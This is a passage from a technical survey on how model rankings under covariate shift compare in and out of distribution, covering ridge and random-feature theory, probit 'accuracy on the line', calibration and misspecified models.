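With unequal variances the condition excludes far more. It fails for any shift that moves variance from P's high-variance directions to its low-variance ones, even if all the coefficients are equal. This happens in the earlier example, where Σ_P = diag(1, 0.1), the two variances are exchanged on Q and β* = (1, 1). There, a penalty of 0 beat a penalty of 1 on P and lost to it on Q. Isotropic training inputs make a universal line much easier to obtain, although LeJeune and colleagues' description of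 their simplifying assumptions as losing little generality is fair for the proof.

### Wider models on the same line

Models from a narrower family can still fall on a line under shifts that violate the general condition. The best-known case is a family of models that differ only in size. Tripuraneni and colleagues study random-feature regression, which multiplies the inputs by a random matrix, passes each result through a nonlinear function, and fits a linear model to the h outputs. This model is a neural network with one hidden layer of width h whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. The nonlinear function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

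They let n, p and h grow together and assume Gaussian inputs, an outcome linear in the inputs, and normally distributed coefficients with equal average strength. Assuming a linear outcome is less restrictive than it sounds because such models can learn only linear functions in this regime, and any nonlinear part of the outcome acts like extra label noise.

Without a ridge penalty, a model with h > n fits the training data exactly. Their formulas for this overparameterised regime simplify to

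E_P = E_P(∞) + (σ² + J)·n/(h − n)

E_Q = E_Q(∞) + θ(σ² + J)·n/(h − n)

Here E_P(∞) and E_Q(∞) are the excess risks at infinite width, provided the average variance of the inputs is the same on P and Q. J and the slope θ depend on the covariance matrices, on p/n and on the nonlinear function, but not on the width. Extra width only reduces the noise from the random weights and leaves the shrinkage in each direction unchanged. Because only this noise varies with width, the points must lie on a line for any two covariance matrices.

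One of their settings has n = 2p, ReLU features and noise variance 0.01. A quarter of the directions have variance 3 on P and 0.4 on Q, and the rest have variance 1/3 on P and 1.2 on Q. The signal has variance 1 on both distributions. The formulas give:

| Width h | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 0.2n | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0.5n | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| 2n | 0.256 | 0.479 |
| 4n | 0.134 | 0.303 |
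| 11n | 0.091 | 0.242 |
| infinite | 0.073 | 0.215 |

The last four rows lie exactly on a line with slope 1.44. Each increase in width lowers the risk on both distributions and lowers it more on Q, so the gap between the two risks falls from 0.22 to 0.14. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that this gap never grows with width in the overparameterised regime when the shift is hard (as explained below) and leaves the average variance unchanged.

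The models in the first three rows are underparameterised, meaning they have fewer features than training examples. Here the width also sets how strongly the model shrinks each direction, so two quantities vary and the models no longer fall on a single line. In this example the ranking also differs between P and Q, since doubling the width from 0.1n to 0.2n lowers the excess risk on P but raises it on Q. A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1 on both, which is better than all three narrow models on Q but worse than all three on P.

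### What a ridge penalty does to the line

With a small ridge penalty, models of different widths still fall approximately on a line. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that at a penalty of 0.005 the overparameterised models looked collinear, and the deviations were visible only when plotted separately.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, bound the deviation. For a small penalty λ, the distance from the line is at most a constant times

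(λ + √(λp/h)) / (1 − n/h + √(λp/h))²

plus smaller terms. The bound vanishes as λ goes to zero, which recovers the exact line. When h is close to n, the denominator is small and the bound allows large deviations. The constant is unspecified, so the result does not say how small a lead on P can be before it stops being reliable.

Ridge penalties can cause a larger failure if the shift changes the overall scale of the inputs. A change of scale alone would preserve every comparison between linear predictors, but a nonlinear function can respond proportionally more to small inputs than to large ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues use one such function, z·exp(−z²), and a shift that lowers the average variance from 1 to 0.25. A model that has learned the right coefficients on P then overestimates the signal on Q by a factor of 2.8. With the penalty fixed at 0.1, extra width eventually raised the error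 on Q, even in the overparameterised regime. The rise disappeared when they tuned the penalty on Q at each width.

### Tuning the penalty at each width

Developers usually tune the penalty for each model size, which changes the family of models again. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, at infinite width, the best penalty does not depend on the shift if the average input variance stays the same. A developer can therefore tune on P without losing performance on Q, as in linear ridge regression with random coefficients. The nonlinear function itself acts as a ridge penalty, of about 0.36 for ReLU when the inputs have average variance 1. In their units the best total penalty equals the noise variance σ², so the best explicit penalty is proportional to σ² − 0.36 and is negative when σ² is below 0.36.

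At finite width, the penalty that minimizes error on P differs from the one that minimizes error on Q. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared the two for ReLU features with n = 2p and noise variance 1. The error on Q never rose with width when they tuned the penalty on Q, but tuning on P left a peak in that error for hard shifts, so over some range of widths a wider model did worse on Q. Tuning removes the peak when there is no shift, so in this range the wider model had lower error on P but higher error on Q.

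The peak is not at h = n, where untuned models peak, and Tripuraneni and colleagues suspect it has a different origin. The two penalties differed most in underparameterised models, where a hard shift required a much larger penalty on Q than on P. For h > n the two penalties were similar, and near h = 2n they were equal for every shift strength tested, which Tripuraneni and colleagues could not explain.

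### Which shift is harder is another question

Tripuraneni and colleagues also rank shifts by difficulty. To compare two shifted distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, they take the ratio of the variance on Q₁ to the variance on Q₂ along each eigenvector of Σ_P. Q₂ is harder if this ratio never falls as the training variance along the eigenvectors increases, and if Q₁ has no more total variance than Q₂. They call a shift hard if it is harder than no shift. Hard shifts put relatively more weight on directions in which the training data vary little.

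If both shifts keep the average variance of P and the label noise is small, every random-feature model has at least as high an error on the harder shift as on the easier one. This does not show which of two models has the lower error on the same distribution, which is what matters when choosing between them. The shift in the table of widths is hard in this sense, and it keeps the order of the wide models but reverses the order of some narrow ones. Difficulty does constrain the slope of the line for overparameterised models, which is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one when the average variance is unchanged.

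The ranking also leaves many pairs of shifts unordered. Tripuraneni and colleagues construct one such pair for which the harder shift depends on the model's width.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Gaussian inputs are the less worrying assumption, because the condition γ = κ does not depend on normality for ridge regression. The risk formula of Patil and colleagues requires only that the inputs be linear mixtures of independent variables with bounded moments of slightly more than fourth order, and it does not assume a linear relation between input and outcome. When Σ_P = I, the formula splits into the same two parts, which are multiplied by γ and κ on Q.

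These results do not cover inputs with heavier tails. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) examines how far the risk of one fitted model can differ from the high-dimensional prediction. Without a penalty, the risk depends on the inverses of the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, and a few very small eigenvalues can make it far larger than predicted. Any positive penalty keeps these terms bounded. The exact line across widths applies to models without a penalty, for which single training runs are least predictable.

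The coefficients matter much more. If they are drawn independently of each other and of Σ_Q, then γ approaches κ as p grows, and no other condition is needed for the line. With 800 normal coefficients and the variances of 0.1 and 1.9 used above, γ typically falls within about 0.045 of κ = 1. If only ten randomly chosen coefficients are non-zero, the typical distance is 0.45. So when a task depends on only a few features, γ can be far from κ by chance, even when p is large.

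Real shifts may also favour the features that matter to the task. In LeJeune and colleagues' example, strokes and loops distinguish handwritten digits, and some of these features are more frequent and stronger in the embellished historical digits of ARDIS than in MNIST. For object detection, by contrast, they found that all the main feature directions were larger on VOC 2012, which is closer to a task-independent shift.

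Lee and colleagues tested random-feature models on real images, with 1,000 training examples, 3,072 pixel values per image and widths from 3,000 to 49,000. The models had no penalty, so under the theory their risks should lie on a line. The risks had no clear linear trend, especially for a fogged version of Tiny ImageNet and for tissue images from a second hospital. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the relation between input and label. Like the removal of digits from MNIST, fog can change the best linear predictor, even though it does not change what an image shows.

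*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) extends the formulas to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on small batches of examples. It derives the risk under covariate shift for linear and random-feature models during training. Its formula for the unfitted signal has the same two terms as the ridge formula, with training time in place of the penalty, so one could use it to check whether models stopped at different times keep their order.

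There is much less exact theory for in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its input. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, reports that precise formulas for ID and OOD error in the proportional regime are largely missing even for simplified architectures. Most of the rigorous results on in-context learning concern linear regression tasks or a single layer of linear attention, a simplified building block of language models.

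## Does the answer change with the error measure or the penalty?

For squared error, the high-dimensional theory guarantees the same ranking of models in and out of distribution only under task-independent shifts (γ = κ). If we use the same models as binary classifiers and measure their error rate, the ranking stays the same even when γ and κ differ. The logistic and hinge losses also depend on how confident the predictions are, and they can reverse the ranking even when γ = κ.

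### Wrong answers depend on an angle

Suppose the correct label is positive when xᵀβ* > 0, and a linear classifier predicts positive when xᵀβ > 0. The classifier is wrong when these two scores have opposite signs. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, LeJeune and colleagues derive the error rate from r, the correlation between the two scores.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation does not change its sign. We can then write the classifier's score as r times the true score plus √(1 − r²) times an independent standard normal variable g. The true score and g are the coordinates of a random point in a plane, and every direction from the origin is equally likely. The true score is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and the classifier's score is positive on one side of a second line, rotated from the first by arccos(r). The signs differ in the two wedges between the lines,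 which take up 2·arccos(r) of the full angle 2π, so

R = arccos(r) / π

A correlation r of 0 gives an error of 50%, 0.95 gives about 10%, and 0.99 gives 4.5%. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number doesn't change r, so uniform shrinkage causes no wrong answers, even though it can dominate the squared error at large penalties.

### Why γ and κ may differ

In the high-dimensional theory, a trained model behaves like av plus noise of total squared length N, where v is the learnable part of β*. When P has the same variance in every direction it covers, the squared correlation on P is a²‖v‖²/(a²‖v‖² + N). Since r = cos(πR_P),

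tan²(πR_P) = N / (a²‖v‖²)

The error therefore depends on a and N only through the ratio of noise to signal, whereas squared error depends on both separately. The shift multiplies the signal part by γ and the noise part by κ. If Q has no signal in directions that P leaves out (μ = 1), then

tan(πR_Q) = √(κ/γ) · tan(πR_P)

The right-hand side increases with R_P, so any two models rank in the same order on P and Q for any γ and κ. With κ/γ = 5, a model with 10% error on P has 20% error on Q, and a model with 5% error on P has 10.8% error on Q.

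The previous section compared ridge models at three penalties under two shifts, both with κ = 1, and squared error ranked the penalties differently on P and on each Q. If we count how often the same models get the sign of xᵀβ* wrong, all three columns agree:

| λ | Error on P | Error on Q, γ = 0.17 | Error on Q, γ = 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 36.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.16 | 17.6% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
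| 1.5 | 20.6% | 34.1% | 16.2% |

In a simulation with κ = 5γ, LeJeune and colleagues fitted ridge and logistic regression to yes-or-no labels, 20% of which were wrong, and ridge regression to noiseless numerical labels. Models from all three groups lay close to the same curve. Wrong labels in the test data also preserve the order of the models if they are equally likely at every input and their share e is below one half, because the measured error, e + (1 − 2e)R, then rises with R.

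### The error floor

If Q has signal in directions that P leaves out, μ is greater than 1 and the relation becomes

sec²(πR_Q) = μ + (μκ/γ) · tan²(πR_P)

where sec is 1/cos. A classifier that is perfect on P still ignores the unseen part of the signal, which sometimes changes the right answer. The simulation had μ = 8/7, which gives a floor of 11.5%:

| Error on P | Error on Q, μ = 1 | Error on Q, μ = 8/7 |
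|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 10.8% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| 25% | 36.6% | 37.5% |

The order is the same in every column, but the curve is almost flat near the floor. Reducing the error on P from 1% to zero improves the result on Q by only 0.2 points, so in a model of finite size, random variation could easily reverse the order of two such classifiers.

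LeJeune and colleagues fitted this curve to their handwritten-digit experiment, choosing μ and κ/γ separately for each neural network architecture. The curve fit most architectures well but not ResNet50. Several networks did worse on ARDIS when they reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST. LeJeune and colleagues attribute this to features that change during training, whereas the theory assumes fixed features.

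### Unequal training variances

LeJeune and colleagues also give the condition for arbitrary covariance matrices. It uses the functions Γ, Λ and Θ of the effective penalty b from the previous section, together with Ω_P and Ω_Q, the variances of the true signal on P and Q, divided by p. A monotonic relation exists if and only if there are a positive number ρ and a number u such that, for every b > 0,

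Ω_QΘ_Q/Γ_Q² = ρ · Ω_PΘ_P/Γ_P²

Ω_QΛ_Q/Γ_Q² = ρ · Ω_PΛ_P/Γ_P² + u

The relation is then sec²(πR_Q) = ρ·sec²(πR_P) + u. The first equation concerns noise relative to signal. The second concerns how the model's direction changes when ridge regression shrinks some coefficients more than others. Any shift that meets the squared-error condition also meets this one. If P has equal variance in every direction it covers, neither side varies with b, and every shift with the same eigenvectors meets this condition.

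When the training variances are unequal, the order can reverse. In the earlier example, Σ_P = diag(1, 0.1), Q swaps the two variances, both coefficients are 1 and σ²/n = 0.1. Suppose we copy each feature many times, so that chance differences between training sets average out, and keep many more examples than features. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 then lowers the error on P from 12.8% to 12.6% but raises it on Q from 24.3% to 27.9%. The larger penalty almost removes the coefficients of the features with low variance on P, which matter most on Q.

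The guarantee also depends on restricting the predictors to ridge-penalised linear models. *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) proves that covariate shift is neither necessary nor sufficient for monotonicity, using binary classification examples in which the risk is the share of wrong answers.

### The probit line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that many image classifiers lie close to a straight line when their in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out accuracies near 100%. This can straighten a curve, but it cannot change the ranking of the classifiers, because the probit is an increasing function. On ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, two newly collected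 test sets, the probit scale raised the fit (R²) from 0.98 to 1.0.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yu, where u is a fixed vector, plus normal noise with standard deviation τ in every direction. Under Q, u becomes k₁u + k₂δ, where δ is a random direction of length 1, and τ becomes k₃τ. For a linear classifier with coefficients β, the product y·xᵀβ is normal with mean βᵀu and standard deviation τ‖β‖ on P. The answer is right when this product is positive, so the accuracy on P is Φ(βᵀu/(τ‖β‖)). The same calculation for Q gives

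Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (k₁/k₃) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + (k₂/(k₃τ)) · βᵀδ/‖β‖

In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector, so the last term is of order 1/√p, and the rest is a line through the origin. Miller and colleagues simulated 100,000 input dimensions with k₁ = 0.7, k₂ = 0.5, k₃ = 1 and τ ≈ 0.032. With these values, an accuracy of 90% on P corresponds to 81.5% on Q without the last term. With the last term included, the accuracy on Q is between 77.7% and 84.9% with 95% probability.

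The argument needs a shift direction that is independent of the classifier. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues replaced δ with a vector of length 0.03 pointing directly against one classifier, and the linear relationship no longer held. By the formula, this shift would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 90% on P to 66% on Q. Extra training data that contain information about δ also moved classifiers off the line.

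Most of these shifts are not covariate shifts, because the probability of a class at a given input depends on u/τ². A shift leaves that ratio unchanged only if k₂ = 0 and k₁ = k₃².

### Two similar curves

For μ = 1, the relation of LeJeune and colleagues can also be written as

log tan(πR_Q) = log tan(πR_P) + ½ log(κ/γ)

This is a line with slope 1 after a log-tangent transformation. LeJeune and colleagues note that the transformation resembles the probit, since (1/π)·arctan(eᵗ) and ½Φ(t/√2) differ by at most 0.01 for all t. They suggest that when a dataset is collected again, the shift may leave no signal in unseen directions but change how strongly the input varies in directions that matter to the task.

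The resemblance is weaker for accurate models. The approximation uses the probit of twice the error, whereas Miller and colleagues plot the probit of accuracy, and a difference of 0.01 is large when the error itself is 1%. If we choose the constants so that both theories turn an error of 10% into 20%, they agree on the order of every pair but not on the size of the errors:

| Error on P | Error on Q, log-tangent line | Error on Q, probit line |
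|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 25% | 36.6% | 32.9% |

### How a change of covariance breaks the probit line

If the noise in the mixture model has covariance S_P on P and S_Q on Q, with the same u on both, the probits of the accuracies on P and Q are βᵀu/√(βᵀS_Pβ) and βᵀu/√(βᵀS_Qβ). Their ratio is the same for every β if and only if S_Q = kS_P for some constant k, the same condition that preserved every comparison of squared errors. The line then has slope 1/√k.

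Even adding equal, independent noise to every input breaks the line, unless S_P already has equal variance in every direction. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, 490 inputs had noise variance 1/2 and ten had 1/200, and the shift added 1/8 to all of them. This multiplies the variance by 1.25 for the 490 inputs and by 26 for the other ten. Suppose u has length 1 and equal entries, and compare the best classifier for P with one that gives every input equal weight:

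| Classifier | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Best for P | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Equal weights | 92.3% | 89.9% |

The first relies on the ten inputs that are almost free of noise on P. Added noise of variance s increases the variance of a classifier's score by s‖β‖², so limiting ‖β‖² should help on Q. Of the linear models in the simulation, only those with strong ridge penalties did well on Q. Logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients) did not.

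Miller and colleagues also tested the role of covariance by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise had equal variance in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

### Losses that depend on confidence

Accuracy ignores how sure a classifier is. Suppose two classifiers give identical answers, with an error of 10% on P and 20% on Q, but one always reports 90% confidence and the other 80%. The logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averages:

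| Confidence | Loss on P | Loss on Q |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.545 |
| 80% | 0.362 | 0.500 |

The order reverses because the confidence that minimises the loss equals the accuracy, and the accuracy has changed.

LeJeune and colleagues found the same problem in high dimensions. They drew a million pairs of true and predicted scores from P and from Q, with γ = κ = 1 and μ = 1.2, and varied only the signal strength a. Misclassification error was monotonic, but the logistic and hinge losses were not. The hinge loss is zero for correct predictions with a score of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Squared error would preserve the ranking of predictors under this shift, since γ = κ.

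We can calculate the logistic loss in this set-up for two values of a:

| a | Error on P | Error on Q | Logistic loss on P | Logistic loss on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.5% | 13.8% | 0.155 | 0.303 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 13.5% | 0.073 | 0.403 |

Increasing a makes the predicted scores larger as well as more accurate, which always lowers the loss on P. The error on Q cannot fall below 13.4%, and each remaining mistake adds more to the loss as the scores grow, so the loss on Q starts to rise when a is about 9.

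The squared-error proof relies on linearity, which also holds for misclassification error after the sec² transformation, but not for the logistic and hinge losses. The simulation shows that the general guarantee fails, but it varies *a* while fixing the noise, which may not match any family of models that a developer would train. A narrower family could still keep its order.

### Penalties other than ridge

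Changing the penalty can also break the relation, even for misclassification. With equal training variances, ridge regression shrinks all coefficients by the same factor, while an ℓ1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from large coefficients and sets small ones to zero. The resulting errors then depend on the sizes of the true coefficients, and a shift that gives more weight to large or small coefficients has effects that γ and κ do not describe.

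For example, suppose there are many features, half with a coefficient of 1 and half with a coefficient of 0.25. All have variance 1 on P, while on Q the first half has variance 0.1 and the second half 1.9. One model is trained on unlimited data with an ℓ1 penalty just large enough to remove the small coefficients. Another is trained with almost no penalty on a smaller sample, chosen so that its error on P is 10%. The first model has an error of 7.8% on P and 26.4% on Q, while the second has 10% on P and 19.8% on Q.

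LeJeune and colleagues show that the relation still holds for task-independent shifts, and for other penalties that, like ℓ1, apply to each coefficient separately. If Q's variances are unrelated to the coefficients, weighting by those variances doesn't change averages over features. In the example, the shift would leave both errors unchanged if half of each group had variance 0.1 and the other half 1.9. The argument requires the variances to be unrelated to the coefficients, and equal γ and κ are not enough to show this because they could be equal by coincidence.

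### Choosing a validation metric

LeJeune and colleagues advise developers to validate on a measure that should be monotonic, such as misclassification error, instead of the training loss. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) give some support for this in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. Classification error on ID data predicted OOD classification error better than any other ID measure they computed, including the log-likelihood (minus the logistic loss). On image data in general, *Don't stop me now* (2026) found that the metric of interest was among the most reliable criteria for choosing a training checkpoint, though no criterion was best in every setting.

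This evidence concerns how well developers can predict OOD accuracy, which may not be what users need. A doctor who orders a test whenever the risk exceeds 5% needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among patients given a risk of 5%, about 5% have the disease. A classifier can have the best possible accuracy on every input distribution and still be badly calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives an example in which the true probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), while the model predicts 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ˣ). Both are above one half exactly when x is positive, so no covariate shift can make another classifier more accurate. But at x = 0.5 the model predicts 92% when the true probability is 62%, while at x = 0 it is exactly right. A covariate shift can therefore change the standard measure of calibration error for the same model.

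The same gap appears when language models judge whether other models' answers are correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a strictly increasing adjustment of a judge's scores never changes how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. A ranking measure therefore cannot show whether the adjustment improved or worsened the probabilities. In their experiments, adjustments fitted on other tasks raised the average loss from decisions to accept an answer or abstain from 0.507 to 0.728, because they pushed many scores below the acceptance threshold. Each task had only 40 examples, and a change of task can alter more than the inputs.

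It is also unclear whether ID calibration can guide the choice. Wenzel and colleagues found that, among the measures they studied, calibration was the one whose ID value least predicted its OOD value. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports a more encouraging result, that accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on OOD images. Both findings can be true, because if more accurate models are also better calibrated on Q, accuracy on P may be a better guide to calibration on Q than calibration on P is.

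For numerical predictions, users may need an interval that contains the outcome 95% of the time (95% coverage). *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods for producing these intervals on seven engineering datasets. Under hard shifts, which mostly meant inputs outside the training range, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Improvements from tuning on ID data predicted improvements under mild shifts, but their rank correlation with improvements under hard shifts was only 0.04.

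## How do misspecified models and nuisance features reverse the ordering?

Most of the exact results so far assume a well-specified model, for which the same coefficients, β*, are best on both P and Q. When the model is misspecified, the best coefficients depend on the input distribution, so the ranking of two predictors can reverse even when the shift leaves every mean, variance and covariance unchanged.

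### The best linear predictor moves

Write f(x) for the average outcome at input x, which covariate shift leaves alone. Let β_Q be the coefficients with the lowest risk on Q among all linear predictors, and let M_Q be the mean of xxᵀ on Q, including the constant input 1 if the model has an intercept. The error of a linear predictor β then splits into three parts:

y − xᵀβ = ε + (f(x) − xᵀβ_Q) − xᵀ(β − β_Q)

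Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, call ε the noise and f(x) − xᵀβ_Q the nonlinearity. When we square this and average over Q, the cross terms vanish. The noise has mean zero at every x. The nonlinearity multiplied by any input also averages to zero on Q, because otherwise a change in that input's coefficient would lower the risk and β_Q would not be the best choice. So

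R_Q(β) = (β − β_Q)ᵀ M_Q (β − β_Q) + A_Q + σ²

where A_Q is the average squared nonlinearity on Q. The risk on P has the same form, with β_P, M_P and A_P.

Unlike in the well-specified case, the quadratic can have different centres on the two distributions, β_P on P and β_Q on Q. If they differ, their ranking reverses, because β_P has the lowest risk on P and β_Q has the lowest on Q. Preserving every comparison between linear predictors therefore requires β_P = β_Q as well as M_Q = kM_P.

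The ordering can reverse even when P and Q have equal covariances. Suppose y = x² exactly. On P, x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. On Q, x is 2 with probability 1/5 and −0.5 with probability 4/5. Under both distributions, x has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Predictor | R_P | R_Q |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 1 + 1.5x | 2.25 | 0 |

Each predictor is perfect on one distribution and equally bad on the other. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the best slope for predicting x² from x is the average of x³, which is 0 on P and 1.5 on Q. A developer who compared only the means and covariances of the inputs would not notice this shift.

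### One curve, four lines

For a smoother example, let y = x² again, with x uniform between 0 and 1 under P and between 1 and 2 under Q. The candidates are straight lines:

| Line | R_P | R_Q |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 (best on P) | 0.0056 | 1.339 |
| 2x − 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2x − 1/2 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 3x − 13/6 (best on Q) | 1.339 | 0.0056 |

The curve's average slope is 1 on the training range and 3 on the shifted range, so the line that fits it closely in training falls far below it on Q. The lines x − 1/6 and 3x − 13/6 differ by 2 − 2x, which has a mean square of 4/3 on Q. By the formula, adding A_Q = 0.0056 gives a risk of 1.339 on Q.

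The line x − 1/6 has 1/36 the risk of 2x − 1 on P but almost 7 times its risk on Q. More training data would not help, because least squares with unlimited data returns exactly x − 1/6.

The line 2x − 1/2 is a better compromise. It is never more than 0.5 from the curve between 0 and 2, so its risk cannot exceed 0.25 on either range. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies model classes in which some predictor is within a fixed distance of f at every input, which guarantees that this predictor has low error on both distributions. Training on P does not find this line, however. If the density ratio q/p never exceeded some B, the best line for P would have an error of at most 0.25B on Q, but the two ranges don't overlap, so there is no such B.

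The result that a ridge path keeps its order with unlimited data and shared directions can also fail under misspecification. In an example with the ranges swapped, a model with one coefficient and no intercept trains on inputs between 1 and 2 and predicts on inputs between 0 and 1. The directions are shared because there is only one input. Least squares sets the coefficient to 1.61, which is too steep for the lower range, where 0.75 is best. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8/3 lowers the coefficient to 0.75. The risk rises steadily from 0.17 to 1.89 on the training range and falls steadily from 0.26 to 0.01 on the lower range, so any two penalties between 0 and 8/3 have opposite rankings on the two ranges.

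### Shimodaira's result

Statisticians often say that covariate shift matters only for misspecified models. The claim goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal despite the shift if the model is correctly specified. If the model is misspecified, the asymptotically optimal fit weights each training example by the density ratio q/p, though this weighting causes problems in small samples.

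In *Lecture 3*, Feng and Tian (2024) give a short proof that the best fit of a well-specified model does not depend on the input distribution. At each input x, the true conditional distribution of y has the highest expected log-likelihood of all the distributions in the model, so it also has the highest average over x under any input distribution. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses this property as its definition of a well-specified model.

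Shimodaira's own example is a straight line fitted to y = x³ − x plus noise. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, reproduced it with 100 training points. The training inputs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the shifted inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. They found that the line fitted to the training data predicted the shifted data very poorly. With unlimited data, the excess risks are:

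| Predictor | E_P | E_Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5x − 0.25 (best line on P) | 0.375 | 0.203 |
| Always 0 | 0.438 | 0.052 |
| −0.73x (best line on Q) | 0.886 | 0.004 |

The order on Q is the exact reverse of the order on P. The curve falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises outside that range. Nearly half of the training inputs lie on a rising part, but only about 5% of the shifted ones do, so the best slope changes sign. The best line for P has a lower error on Q than on P, so a developer who looked only at the size of the error after deployment would see an improvement, although always predicting 0 would have had a quarter of the error on Q.

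Shimodaira's result concerns the best estimator in the limit of unlimited data, so it does not rule out the reversals between well-specified ridge models described earlier.

### Omitted inputs and proxies

A model can also be misspecified because it lacks an input that matters. Suppose the length of a hospital stay is the sum of a patient's age and severity of illness, which are uncorrelated and each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The records omit severity but include the number of tests doctors ordered, on the same scale. Tests have no effect on the length of the stay. At the first hospital, doctors order more tests for sicker patients, and the correlation between tests and severity is 0.9. The second hospital runs its tests on a fixed schedule, and the correlation is 0.

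Given all three inputs, this is a pure covariate shift, because patients with the same age, severity and tests stay equally long at both hospitals. But a developer who sees only age and tests finds that the expected stay is age + 0.9 × tests at the first hospital (if the inputs are normally distributed) and just age at the second. Leaving out severity makes a change in the inputs look like a change in the rule that determines the outcome.

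Compare a model that uses only age with one that predicts age + 0.9 × tests. The age-only model has a risk of 1 at both hospitals, which is the variance of severity. The other model's risk depends on the correlation r between tests and severity at the hospital where doctors use it:

| Correlation r | Risk with tests | Risk without tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (first hospital) | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 1 |
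| 0.45 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 (second hospital) | 1.81 | 1 |

The number of tests is a proxy for severity, and using it cuts the risk at the first hospital by more than 80%. The model with the proxy has lower risk than the model without it only if the correlation keeps more than half of its original strength. Checking the model on the first hospital's records would not reveal this problem, because there it has the correct form for its inputs and its errors show no pattern.

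Huang and colleagues describe a real example of this structure. Most women who attend breast screening are middle-aged and have probably been screened in the preceding three years, so a sample of them contains few cases of cancer. Huang and colleagues count this as a change in the probability of disease given the inputs. If the inputs included each woman's screening history, part of that change would instead be a change in the distribution of the inputs.

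Planted shortcuts, which are features made to correlate with the label in training, can produce large reversals. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares two ways of training text classifiers on data with such shortcuts. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose relation to the label is the same across several training environments. Ordinary training had the higher ID accuracy in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the shortcut was inverted in the test data, ordinary training had the lower accuracy in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Inverting the shortcut is a harsher change than most developers will meet, and some of these set-ups are not covariate shifts because the label generates the shortcut.

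### Memorised noise

A reversal can also occur when the model class contains the true rule and no input is missing. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces it to wrong labels in the training data combined with many nuisance features, which are inputs that don't affect the label.

A classifier cannot fit wrong labels using the signal alone, so one that fits every training example exactly has to use the nuisance features. Suppose a classifier scores each input +1 or −1 from the signal alone, always with the correct sign, and there are 10,000 independent nuisance features with variance 1. Of 1,000 training labels, 100 are wrong. The smallest set of nuisance coefficients that fits all 1,000 labels has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 0.21. On fresh data from P, the nuisance features then add random noise with standard deviation 0.21 to a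 score of ±1, and the classifier makes about one mistake in a million.

Now suppose Q shifts every nuisance feature by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift changes the score very little, but the 10,000 shifts together lower it by about 1.7. The model then classifies nearly every positive example as negative, and its error rises to about 50%. Without the 100 wrong labels, the nuisance coefficients would be zero and the shift would have no effect.

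The reversal depends on the direction of the shift. If each feature moved by 0.1 up or down at random, the score would typically change by only 0.02. The shift in the example raises the mean square of the nuisance features by 1% on average, which would be κ = 1.01 in the high-dimensional theory. But along the direction in which all the features move together, the mean square rises by a factor of 101. The theory predicts a line because a model's noise errors are unrelated to Q's variances and average out. Here the errors are related to the shift, so the extreme ratio C matters again.

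### The lower bound

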